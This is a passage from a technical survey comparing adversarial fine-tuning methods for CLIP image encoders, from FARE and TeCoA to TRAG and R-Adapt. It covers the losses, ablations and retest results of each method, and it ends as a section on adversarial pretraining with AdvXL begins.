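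The proof first scales all three vectors to length 1. A cosine is then an inner product, and the inner product of a vector with a unit vector can't exceed the vector's length (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

$$|\cos(v,t)-\cos(u,t)|=\left|\left\langle\frac{t}{\|t\|},\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right\rangle\right|\le\left\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right\|$$

Adding and subtracting v/‖u‖ inside the last expression splits it into two parts:

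$$\left\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right\|\le\frac{\|v-u\|}{\|u\|}+\frac{\big|\|u\|-\|v\|\big|}{\|u\|}\le\frac{2\|v-u\|}{\|u\|}$$

The last step holds because the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the distance between them. Swapping u and v gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator, and taking the smaller of the two bounds gives the theorem.

Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and, as in the earlier example, its cosine is 0.28 with the dog text and 0.25 with the wolf text. If the embedding moves by a distance d, each cosine can change by at most 0.2d. In the worst case the dog cosine falls and the wolf cosine rises by that amount, so the lead of 0.03 shrinks by 0.4d. The theorem guarantees the label only if 0.4d is less than 0.03, so d must be less than 0.075, which is under 1% of the embedding's length.

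Real encoders move embeddings much further than the limit. FARE⁴'s mean squared distance of 47.6 on clean images corresponds to a distance of about 6.9, which is about 90 times the limit. An embedding would need a length of about 920 for the theorem to guarantee its label after such a move, and CLIP's embeddings are far shorter.

A more careful calculation raises the limit. If u and v have equal lengths, the factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary. Two class texts also usually point in similar directions, so a move can't raise one cosine and lower the other by the full amount. With equal lengths and a cosine of 0.76 between the two texts, the limit rises from 0.075 to about 0.43, which is still only a sixteenth of the distance FARE⁴'s embeddings typically move.

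Most labels still don't change, because the embedding rarely moves in exactly the direction that favours a wrong class. FARE⁴ labels 70.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.9% for the original. The theorem supports choosing this loss, but it doesn't certify the encoders trained with it.

The same algebra covers attacked images, because the proof never uses the fact that u and v come from the same image. Replacing v with the new encoder's embedding of an altered image z gives

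$$|\cos(\phi(z),t)-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),t)|\le\frac{2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)}}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|}$$

for every allowed z and every text. A small enough loss would therefore guarantee that no allowed attack could change the original CLIP's label for the clean image, whether that label was right or wrong. In the example, the loss would have to be below 0.075², or about 0.0056. FARE⁴'s mean is 81.9, more than 14,000 times as large, and since APGD may have missed the worst altered images, the true maximum could be higher. The evidence that FARE encoders resist attacks therefore has to come from attacking them.

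### Zero-shot results

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, attacking 1,000 images from each. All five encoders below are ViT-L/14 models, and the last three columns are averages over the 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
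| TeCoA² | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE² | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's clear advantage is on clean images, where it beats TeCoA by about 7 points at both training radii. The gap is largest on datasets with fine distinctions that ImageNet's class names don't cover, such as car models, where FARE⁴ scores 63.8% and TeCoA⁴ 37.9%. FARE⁴'s average clean accuracy is still 12 points below the original CLIP's, so the two aren't fully interchangeable even for classification.

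On ImageNet, TeCoA⁴ keeps 44.3% accuracy under attack at 4/255, compared with 33.3% for FARE⁴. This is expected because TeCoA trains with labels, and someone who only needed to classify ImageNet's categories would do better with TeCoA.

FARE is also less robust than TeCoA when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. FARE² and TeCoA² are almost equal at 2/255, but at 4/255 FARE² scores 20.5% and TeCoA² scores 27.0%. ViT-B/32 models trained at 1/255 showed the same pattern. FARE averaged 38.0% and TeCoA 38.2% at the training radius, but at twice that radius FARE averaged 20.1% and TeCoA 26.6%. One likely explanation is that FARE's training only pulls attacked embeddings back to their original positions, which may be close to the boundary between two classes, while TeCoA's also pushes them away from the wrong classes. FARE users should therefore train for the largest radius they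 expect an attacker to use.

At 4/255, FARE⁴'s average lead over TeCoA⁴ is only half a point, and almost all of it comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue scans. FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on PCAM's clean images and 50.2% under attack at either radius. An encoder that put every scan in the same class would get about the same scores, and no attack could lower them. Without PCAM, FARE⁴ averages 31.0% and TeCoA⁴ 30.9%. FARE⁴'s lead of 3.6 points at 2/255 doesn't depend on PCAM.

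FARE also does poorly on satellite photographs, another type of image that is rare in ImageNet. The original CLIP correctly labels 62.6% of the clean images in the EuroSAT dataset, compared with 18.3% for FARE⁴ and 22.5% for TeCoA⁴. FARE's loss keeps embeddings close to the originals on the training images, but evidently not on very different pictures.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* supports the finding about clean accuracy with a separate comparison, which trained ViT-B/16 with both methods at radius 4/255 and tested on 16 datasets. FARE averaged 50.3% on clean images and TeCoA 43.3%. Under AutoAttack, FARE led by 22.4% to 21.8%, but PCAM again accounts for the lead. Without that dataset, TeCoA leads by 21.8% to 20.7%. FARE therefore preserves CLIP's abilities better and is about as robust as TeCoA at the radius used in training.

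### Sim-CLIP compares the encoder with itself

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) argued that FARE's squared distance works poorly in high-dimensional spaces and captures low-level detail at the expense of meaning. They replaced it with cosine similarity and removed the frozen original encoder from the loss. Sim-CLIP feeds the clean and attacked images through the same encoder, an arrangement called a Siamese network, and trains the two outputs to point in the same direction.

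This creates a problem that FARE doesn't have. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would reach a perfect score, since the clean and attacked outputs would always agree. FARE's frozen targets differ from image to image and rule this out. Sim-CLIP relies on a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat one output as a constant while computing the update. With R_c for the clean output, R_p for the attacked one and sg for the stop-gradient, the loss is

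$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}}=-\frac{1}{2}\left[\cos(R_p,\mathrm{sg}(R_c))+\cos(R_c,\mathrm{sg}(R_p))\right]$$

The first term moves the attacked output towards the clean one, and the second moves the clean output towards the attacked one. Earlier methods prevented collapse by contrasting each image with many others in a large batch or by keeping a slowly updated second encoder. The method's project page, SPEED Lab's *Sim-CLIP* (2026), lists needing neither a large batch nor a second encoder of this kind as an advantage, although FARE doesn't need them either.

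The criticism of squared distance is not convincing. FARE compares embeddings, not pixels, and for vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained a FARE model with the sum of absolute differences instead, and its scores changed by at most about half a point. The choice of distance seems to matter much less than the choice of target.

Sim-CLIP's loss leaves out the original encoder, so it lacks the part of FARE's loss that keeps the new encoder compatible. If training rotated all of Sim-CLIP's image embeddings together, every cosine between clean and attacked images would stay the same, but the images would no longer match their texts. The loss also lets the lengths of the embeddings change. Any compatibility must come from starting with CLIP's weights and changing them only a little. Hossain and Imteaj's 2024 formula for the attack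 also uses each image's true label, even though they call the method unsupervised.

Even so, they report better results than FARE's. In zero-shot classification at 2/255, Sim-CLIP⁴'s robust accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher than earlier robust encoders'. In captioning on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, the largest gain was 7.6 CIDEr points at 8/255.

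The attacks used in the captioning tests appear to have been weak. LLaVA with the undefended CLIP still scored 21.8 at 2/255, compared with 4.0 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. With FARE² at 4/255, it scored 86.4, compared with 31.0. Sim-CLIP² also gave LLaVA a higher score on clean images than the original encoder did, 125.6 compared with 121.9. Sim-CLIP may well be competitive with FARE, but its lead could disappear under stronger attacks.

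### Dual adversarial fine-tuning adds captions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, kept FARE's frozen target and added a caption for each image. Their method, DAFT, appeared in July 2026 and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAFT}}=\max\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(n))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(p))+a,\ 0\big)+\gamma\,\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

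where p is the image's own caption and n is the wrong caption in the batch that is most similar to the attacked image. PGD searches for the image z that makes the whole expression as large as possible, and training then makes it smaller. The second term is FARE's distance with a weight γ of 0.5. The first falls to zero once the right caption's cosine exceeds the wrong one's by the margin a, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.2. For example, cosines of 0.31 and 0.25 give a loss of 0.14. CLIP's image-text cosines generally lie between 0 and 0.4, so a margin of 0.2 is demanding.

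Robustness depends on using the most similar wrong caption. With the least similar one, average robust accuracy at 2/255 fell to 0.2%, because the encoder could satisfy the caption term without learning to resist attacks.

Wang and colleagues trained DAFT on COCO, because ImageNet has no established set of captions. They also retrained TeCoA and FARE on COCO at 4/255 and tested all three on 11 zero-shot datasets:

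| Method, trained on COCO | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Compared with FARE, DAFT gains 1.2 and 1.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 0.9 points of clean accuracy. In LLaVA, it raises caption scores under attack by about 2 CIDEr points and question-answering accuracy by about 1 point. FARE's distance contributes more to robustness than the caption term does, since training with the distance alone gave 37.7% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 33.7% for the caption term alone.

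The relative sizes of the two terms may explain why the gains are small. The caption term can't exceed 2.2, while FARE⁴'s squared distance under attack averaged 81.9 on ImageNet. If DAFT's distances are similarly large, they dominate the loss even at half weight.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* combined FARE's distance with a caption loss in 2025, before DAFT, although Wang and colleagues describe DAFT as the first method they know of to use descriptive captions in adversarial training. Other researchers combine FARE's distance with class names. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats encoders trained with the TeCoA and FARE losses as separate experts and aligns their embeddings.

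The choice of training images had a larger effect than the captions. On the same 11 datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues' ImageNet-trained FARE⁴ averaged 62.6% on clean images and 31.0% at 4/255, 8 points higher than DAFT's robust accuracy. Switching from ImageNet to COCO also lowered TeCoA's clean accuracy much more (from 54.6% to 40.4%) than FARE's (from 62.6% to 58.3%). COCO has only 80 object categories, and training an encoder to match so few texts does even less to preserve its relation to all the others.

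## Which later changes to fine-tuning have helped, and why?

TeCoA gains robustness but loses much of its clean accuracy, and FARE loses more accuracy than TeCoA when an attack exceeds the training radius. Later methods are designed to combine the benefits of both. Most keep one of the two losses and add a term to it, while others change the texts, the images or which layers are trained. Nearly all the papers report the best results so far, but their tests use different radii, attacks and training sets, so their averages can't be ranked. Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, and retests by other groups are better evidence of what helps.

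### Copying the original model's predictions

TeCoA's loss rewards only the right label. The original CLIP's probabilities contain more information, for example that a picture of a dog looks somewhat like a wolf and nothing like a truck. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tried to keep this information during training. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss:

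$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PMG}}=L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,z,y)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{Org}}(z)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

Here p(z) lists the class probabilities that the encoder being trained gives for the attacked image z, p(x) lists its probabilities for the clean image x, and p_Org(z) lists the original CLIP's probabilities for z. The KL divergence measures how much two lists differ and is zero when they are equal.

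Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each term by fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, and averaging accuracy over 16 datasets. They attacked the images with 10 PGD steps at a radius of 1/255. TeCoA's loss alone gave 47.0% clean accuracy and 27.0% robust accuracy. Adding the comparison with the original CLIP raised these to 58.3% and 28.4%, so it mainly protected clean accuracy. Adding the comparison between attacked and clean images then raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. Undefended CLIP still scored 17.4% under this attack, so the attack was mild. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, PMG-AFT fell to 17.9% and TeCoA to 10.3%.

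Matching internal features by distance reached 38.3% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy, much worse than matching probabilities. FARE also matches vectors by distance and works well, but its target is the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. PMG-AFT's target comes from the attacked image, which may already mislead the original CLIP. Copying such a target exactly could do more harm than copying rough probabilities.

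### Attention maps and class margins

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness*, used the original CLIP to guide which parts of an image the fine-tuned model matches to the text. They take the vector for each image patch, before CLIP combines the patches, and compute its inner product with the embedding of the true class text. ViT-B/32 has 49 patches, so this gives a 7-by-7 map of how strongly each part of the image matches the text. In their examples, an attack moved the areas of strongest match from an animal's head to the background or to another object.

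Their method, TGA-ZSR, penalises such shifts. With A for the map, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\|A_\phi(z)-A_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2+\beta\,\|A_\phi(x)-A_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

The α term pulls the attacked image's map towards the original CLIP's map of the clean image, and the β term keeps the clean image's map as it was. The β term accounts for most of the improvement. Under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255, the α term raised average robust accuracy from 29.5% to 31.7%, and adding the β term raised it further to 42.0%. Clean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 50.0% with the α term and to 56.5% with both.

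It is strange that a term that never uses an attacked image adds ten points of robustness, and stronger attacks remove most of the gain. TGA-ZSR led PMG-AFT by 42.1% to 32.5% under PGD, but only by 30.86% to 30.78% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement against such attacks is limited. They also lowered β from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack experiments. Because β appears only in the training loss, the two TGA-ZSR scores must come from different models.

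Retests of TGA-ZSR by other groups disagree widely. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack at 1/255, about the same as undefended CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports 10.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, less than half of TeCoA's 21.8%. The drop from 37.9% to almost zero suggests that training made PGD's gradients misleading without making the encoder robust. The larger β may be responsible, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

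*TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) changed the distances between image and text embeddings. The method started from the observation that, with TeCoA, raising the attack radius above the 1/255 used in training increased the wrong class's lead over the right class by an amount that stayed roughly constant throughout training. An encoder that learns to keep a margin at the small radius might therefore have some protection left at the larger one.

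TIMA builds this margin into TeCoA's loss. For a wrong class k that the original CLIP finds fairly plausible for the clean image, the right class y has to lead by

$$\cos(\phi(z),t_y)-\cos(\phi(z),t_k)\ \ge\ m\,(1-\cos(t_y,t_k))$$

where m sets the overall size of the margin. With m at 0.1, for instance, a wolf text whose cosine with the dog text is 0.9 requires a lead of 0.01, and a truck text with a cosine of 0.7 requires 0.03. Ma and colleagues describe this as a larger separation for similar classes, but the formula demands a smaller one. The formula makes geometric sense, because no image can be much closer to one of two nearly identical texts than to the other.

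TIMA also trains the text embeddings. LAAT had spread out CLIP's crowded text embeddings, but Ma and colleagues found that this damaged relations such as the closeness of cats to dogs. TIMA pushes the text embeddings apart too, but adds a KL term that penalises changes in how they match clean images. Ma and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA, PMG-AFT and LAAT, including at radii larger than the one used in training. The AdvFLYP, QT-AFT, SAFT and TRAG papers, all described below, retest earlier methods but leave out TIMA, so the evidence for these gains comes from one group's experiments.

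### Captions instead of class names

A class name describes very little of a picture. QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (July 2025), replaces it with a caption of about 50 words. A multimodal language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, writes one for every ImageNet training image. The loss adds the image-to-text half of CLIP's contrastive loss to FARE's distance:

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c))/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c_j))/\tau}}$$

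where c is the image's own caption, the c_j are all the captions in the batch, and λ is 10. PGD maximises the whole expression, so the attack tries to move the image away from everything the caption mentions, such as colours, background and position. The encoder then has to learn to protect all of these.

With ViT-B/16 and AutoAttack at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% clean and 25.8% robust accuracy on 16 datasets, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. Replacing QT-AFT's captions with class names in the same loss lowered robust accuracy to 23.3%, so the captions account for most of the robustness gain. QT-AFT also leads without PCAM, the two-class set of tissue scans that distorted earlier comparisons, with 24.6% robust accuracy to FARE's 20.7%.

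It is less clear what in the captions helps. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, which the researchers took as evidence that descriptive words matter. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes the adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%, almost as good as the full caption. Shuffling the words gave 24.0%. These differences are small and follow no clear order, so the experiment doesn't establish which kinds of words help. Captions from a smaller model, which were shorter but matched the images about equally well by CLIP's measure, gave 24.7%.

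The benefit also shrinks with a larger encoder. On ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had an average robust accuracy of 24.7%, compared with 25.5% for FARE. Without PCAM, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% and FARE 23.5%. DAFT's human-written captions brought only a small gain over FARE. Captions seem to help, but by less than QT-AFT's first result suggested.

### Attacking several descriptions at once

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, questioned the attacks used in training. TeCoA's attack lowers an image's similarity to one fixed sentence, such as "a photo of a platypus". The researchers attacked images from six ImageNet animal classes this way and checked whether each image's similarity to its class had fallen. It had fallen for 100% of the images when measured with the original sentence, but for only 64.8% when measured with descriptions written by a language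 model, such as one saying that a platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill. With a third measure, which compares such descriptions with many crops of the image, it had fallen for 28.6%. Some attacked images matched the richer descriptions better than the clean images did.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the attack overfits the wording of one sentence, so training on that attack gives the encoder too narrow a defence. The 64.8% figure supports this, but the 28.6% figure is harder to interpret because cropping and resizing also shift the altered pixels relative to the network's patches, which can weaken an attack whatever the text. Both figures count drops in similarity rather than changes of label, and a label can change without a drop if similarity to a wrong class rises. Richer descriptions alone are not a defence, because an attacker who knows them can target them directly.

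Their method, SAFT (February 2026), does this during training. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, and the program keeps the five that CLIP's text encoder places closest to the class name. This filter removes errors such as a dog with wings, and it raised robust accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%. PGD then lowers the image's average cosine with the five descriptions t_1 to t_K, and training raises it again. This average has a simple form:

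$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\phi(z),t_k)=\left\langle\frac{\phi(z)}{\|\phi(z)\|},\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{t_k}{\|t_k\|}\right\rangle$$

The attack on five descriptions therefore only has to work against their averaged text embedding, not against each description separately. SAFT's advantage may come mostly from a better single target for each class.

SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss for the rest of its training, so TGA-ZSR is the natural baseline. With ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and tested at 1/255 on 15 other datasets, SAFT reached 35.4% robust accuracy under 100 PGD steps, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Its lead was smaller under AutoAttack, at 30.1% to 28.9%. Clean accuracy was 55.3% for SAFT and 54.6% for TGA-ZSR. SAFT took about 40% longer per epoch to train and used almost twice the memory.

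Across 13 templates, SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR was 6.4 points on the template used in training and at most 7.0 on the others. The benefit therefore seems general. If it came from making the encoder less dependent on wording, SAFT should have helped most with sentences it hadn't seen. The results for the larger ViT-L/14 need checking, because on three datasets SAFT's accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places (95.64% on STL10, for example), which suggests a failed attack or a copying error.

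### Which changes to an embedding do harm?

Robust training inevitably moves image embeddings. FARE penalises this drift equally in every direction, whereas PMG-AFT penalises only drift that changes the class probabilities. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) analyses both approaches in one framework and proposes a compromise called TRAG.

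Let Δ be the difference between the new embedding of the attacked image and the original embedding of the clean image, both scaled to length 1. Matching embeddings penalises ‖Δ‖². Matching the original CLIP's probabilities for the clean image penalises, for small Δ, approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\langle t_i-t_j,\Delta\rangle^2$$

where p_i is the original probability of class i and the texts t_i also have length 1. Drift counts only if it changes the image's relative similarity to two of the training texts, and each pair of texts has the weight p_i p_j. In the earlier example, drift that confuses dog with wolf has 148 times the weight of drift that confuses dog with truck, and drift that matters only to classes outside the training list may have no weight at all. Such a loss concentrates on the most likely errors but leaves new tasks poorly protected.

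TRAG looks for other meaningful directions in the text encoder. It takes the 1,000 ImageNet class names and computes how each text embedding would respond to small changes in the vectors that represent the words. Directions in which the embedding moves easily probably correspond to differences in meaning, so TRAG penalises image drift along them more heavily. In symbols, J_j is the matrix of derivatives for class name j, which has n_j tokens, and the added penalty is

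$$\lambda\,\Delta^{\top}M_x\,\Delta,\qquad M_x\ \propto\ \sum_j \pi_j(x)\left(\frac{J_jJ_j^{\top}}{n_j}\right)^{1/2}$$

The weights π_j(x) are the original CLIP's probabilities for the clean image, so for a picture of a dog, the directions around dog-like names get most of the weight. The program computes the matrices once, in about six minutes, and then trains with TeCoA's loss plus this penalty.

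TRAG's developers also ran the broadest comparison of these methods under matching test conditions. All the encoders below are ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet at 2/255, then attacked at 2/255 with the two APGD attacks. The averages cover ImageNet and 15 other datasets. AGFT, an earlier method by the same group, replaces class labels with a softened version of the original CLIP's probabilities.

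| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.6% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.6% | 29.3% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| QT-AFT | 56.1% | 29.9% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% |
| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% |
| Common pipeline, matching embeddings | 58.7% | 34.4% |
| Common pipeline, matching probabilities | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| Common pipeline, TRAG's penalty | 59.6% | 35.1% |

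TIMA, SAFT, AdvFLYP and R-Adapt are missing because no result for them matches these conditions. The published methods used their own training settings, such as ten epochs for TeCoA, five for TRAG and two for FARE. The last three rows share one pipeline, so they give the cleanest comparison of the penalties.

Matching embeddings within this pipeline, which is close to adding the losses of TeCoA and FARE, beats every earlier method in the table on both clean and robust accuracy. TRAG's more elaborate penalty adds another 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy. When the developers deliberately assigned the matrices to the wrong class names, TRAG still scored 58.8% clean and 34.8% robust accuracy. The text encoder's responses to particular words therefore contribute little, and most of the improvement must come from combining a classification loss with a limit on drift,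 or from the training settings.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* gives some independent support for the combination, though the effect was smaller. Adding class names to FARE's loss raised robust accuracy from 22.4% to 23.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 50.3% to 49.7%. TRAG has not been independently tested yet. Its lead over AGFT in average robust accuracy falls from 1.5 points to 1.0 without ImageNet, the only dataset in the average that isn't zero-shot.

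The best-confirmed improvement in the table is PMG-AFT's robustness gain over TeCoA. All five other groups that retested both methods under AutoAttack or its two APGD attacks (those behind TGA-ZSR, QT-AFT, SAFT, AdvFLYP and TRAG) found PMG-AFT more robust, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Its claimed gain in clean accuracy is less secure, because *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found almost no difference and Zhang and colleagues found PMG-AFT nearly 6 points worse.

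An encoder that scores well in classification may also work poorly as a drop-in replacement. TRAG's developers put ViT-L/14 versions of the encoders into LLaVA without retraining it and attacked its captions at 2/255 with an ensemble of attacks. AGFT had slightly higher robust accuracy than FARE in classification, 46.8% to 45.0%, but its caption score under attack was only 38.4 CIDEr points, compared with FARE's 70.1. PMG-AFT scored 35.8, QT-AFT 71.3 and TRAG 73.5. Measurements on the smaller encoders suggest that AGFT did worse than FARE because it changed the embeddings more. The mean squared distance between new and original embeddings of clean images, scaled to length 1, was 0.60 for AGFT and 0.16 for FARE. Training an encoder to match the original's probabilities over a list of class names can leave its embeddings quite different, and LLaVA uses the embeddings directly.

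### Returning to web images and captions

AdvFLYP (April 2026), the method in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, is designed to make fine-tuning resemble CLIP's original training. It uses CLIP's full contrastive loss and one million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public web dataset. PGD alters all the images in a batch together to make them as hard as possible to match with their captions, and the vision encoder then learns to match them correctly. The text encoder stays frozen.

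The argument for fine-tuning on web image-text pairs is that ImageNet fine-tuning narrows CLIP, because the pictures cover few subjects and the loss pulls hundreds of different dog pictures towards a single sentence. Web pairs give each picture its own text, but they are noisy, so AdvFLYP adds two limits on drift. The first applies PMG-AFT's pair of KL terms to captions instead of class names. The second keeps the attacked image's embedding close to both the original CLIP's embedding of that attacked image and the new encoder's embedding of the clean image.

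With ViT-B/32 at 1/255, AdvFLYP's contrastive loss alone averaged 54.3% clean accuracy and 34.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 14 datasets, compared with 51.4% and 32.2% for TeCoA. Adding only the KL terms raised robust accuracy to 37.4%, while adding only the embedding term raised clean accuracy to 57.5%. With both, clean accuracy was 55.8% and robust accuracy was 37.7%. As in PMG-AFT's ablation, different terms helped clean and robust accuracy. However, the embedding term helped clean accuracy here, whereas Wang and colleagues found that matching features did harm. AdvFLYP's developers attribute the difference to the noisier web images.

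Changing the data seems to matter as well as changing the loss. Training with the contrastive loss on ImageNet pictures, captioned by a multimodal language model, improved on earlier methods, but by less than training on web data did. Adding more web pairs also steadily improved results. The drawback is lower accuracy on ImageNet itself, where AdvFLYP kept 31.2% under PGD and PMG-AFT, which had trained on ImageNet, kept 39.4%. On four variants of ImageNet with unusual pictures, AdvFLYP led by 20.6% to 19.7%.

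The FARE baseline in these tests looks too weak. It scored 21.0% under AutoAttack, 11 points below TeCoA, although Schlarmann and colleagues had found the two almost equal with the same encoder size and radius.

TRAG's developers later used eight methods to fine-tune CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same captioned web images (CC3M). AdvFLYP averaged 57.0% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy. It beat TeCoA (50.9% and 25.9%), but its robust accuracy was lower than that of FARE (30.1%), PMG-AFT (32.5%) and QT-AFT (32.6%). So AdvFLYP's loss gave it no robustness advantage over these three methods once they had web data too. Web data also did not clearly beat ImageNet. TRAG averaged 39.1% robust accuracy after training on ImageNet and 35.1% after CC3M, while FARE averaged 32.7% and 30.1%. This comparison somewhat favours ImageNet, because the 16 test datasets include ImageNet and two of its variants. Even so,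 the case for web data at this scale rests mainly on one group's results.

### Adapting only the first layers

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a robust encoder make it robust by replacing ordinary CLIP's modules with FARE's, one after another from the input onwards. They tested each hybrid on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. Replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module, where information starts to pass between patches, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the later layers added little robustness, and on a dataset of flower species it gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

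Nie and colleagues found two changes in these early modules. FARE's input layer responds more to smooth shapes and less to fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies. The output of its first attention module now hardly depends on the image. The average cosine similarity between the module's output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

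Their method, R-Adapt (March 2026), imitates both changes and leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. A Gaussian filter first blurs the image slightly by weakening its high spatial frequencies. At the usual setting, it keeps 61% of the signal's strength at a frequency of 40 cycles across the image and 14% at 80. Then the program mixes the first attention module's output h with a fixed matrix A, called the anchor:

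$$\hat h=\alpha A+\beta h$$

In one version, β is zero, so the anchor replaces the module's output and the image reaches later layers only through the connection that bypasses the module. The simplest anchor is ordinary CLIP's response to a white image, which needs no training. Another version uses the response of a robust model such as FARE. The strongest version, R-Adapt⁺, starts from the white-image response and trains only the anchor, for 10 epochs on attacked versions of 2,000 ImageNet images.

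FARE trains on 1.28 million images, 640 times as many as R-Adapt⁺. But FARE goes through its images twice and R-Adapt⁺ goes through its own ten times, so FARE processes only 128 times as many in total (2.56 million compared with 20,000).

Nie and colleagues report average clean accuracy of 67.0% and robust accuracy of 57.2% at 4/255 on 16 datasets, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE. Their version without training scored 66.2% and 48.4%. They label the attack AutoAttack, but the figures are identical to those they list for APGD with cross-entropy loss alone.

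The robust scores are hard to believe. FARE lost only 3.4 points under this attack and TeCoA only 1.4. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, attacks at the same radius roughly halved both encoders' accuracy, and Schlarmann and colleagues found similar drops with APGD. On Caltech256, the complete FARE encoder scored 35.8% in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, far below the 80.7% reported here for ordinary CLIP with two of FARE's modules. One possible explanation is that the attack images were generated against undefended CLIP and reused on the other encoders. That would explain why CLIP's accuracy fell to zero while the others' barely changed.

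The blur is a fixed linear operation, so an attacker with full access could also compute gradients through it and look for smooth changes that survive it. Until another group runs such an attack, R-Adapt's clean accuracy is better established than its robustness. The finding about FARE's first attention module doesn't depend on any attack and may well hold.

R-Adapt also works inside multimodal language models. Nie and colleagues applied it to LLaVA and tested it on 300 COCO images with V-Attack, which tries to make the model misidentify one object in a picture. The attack used a radius of 16/255 and 300 steps. Without a defence, LLaVA's captions still named the original object for 21.3% of the attacked images. With R-Adapt⁺, they named it for 38.7% when the anchor had trained at 4/255, 64.3% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. With the 16/255 anchor, accuracy on questions about the object rose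 from 22.6% to 79.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 100% to 98.3%. The comparison includes no other robust encoder, so it doesn't show whether R-Adapt protects LLaVA better than FARE does. Nie and colleagues report that R-Adapt also makes Qwen3-VL, a newer multimodal model from Alibaba, more robust.

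## What does adversarial pretraining on web-scale image-text data add?

Nearly all the methods described so far start from OpenAI's finished encoder and train it briefly on attacked images. Adversarial pretraining trains the vision encoder on attacked images from the start, using about a billion captioned images from the web. The best encoder made this way has about twice the zero-shot robust accuracy of FARE and TeCoA. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the pretraining itself, because the encoder is also larger, takes larger images and was trained on different data.

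### How AdvXL made large-scale training affordable

Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained image models had about 200 million weights and were mostly trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. In January 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the AdvXL framework in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* and used it to train a model with a billion weights on more than a billion images.

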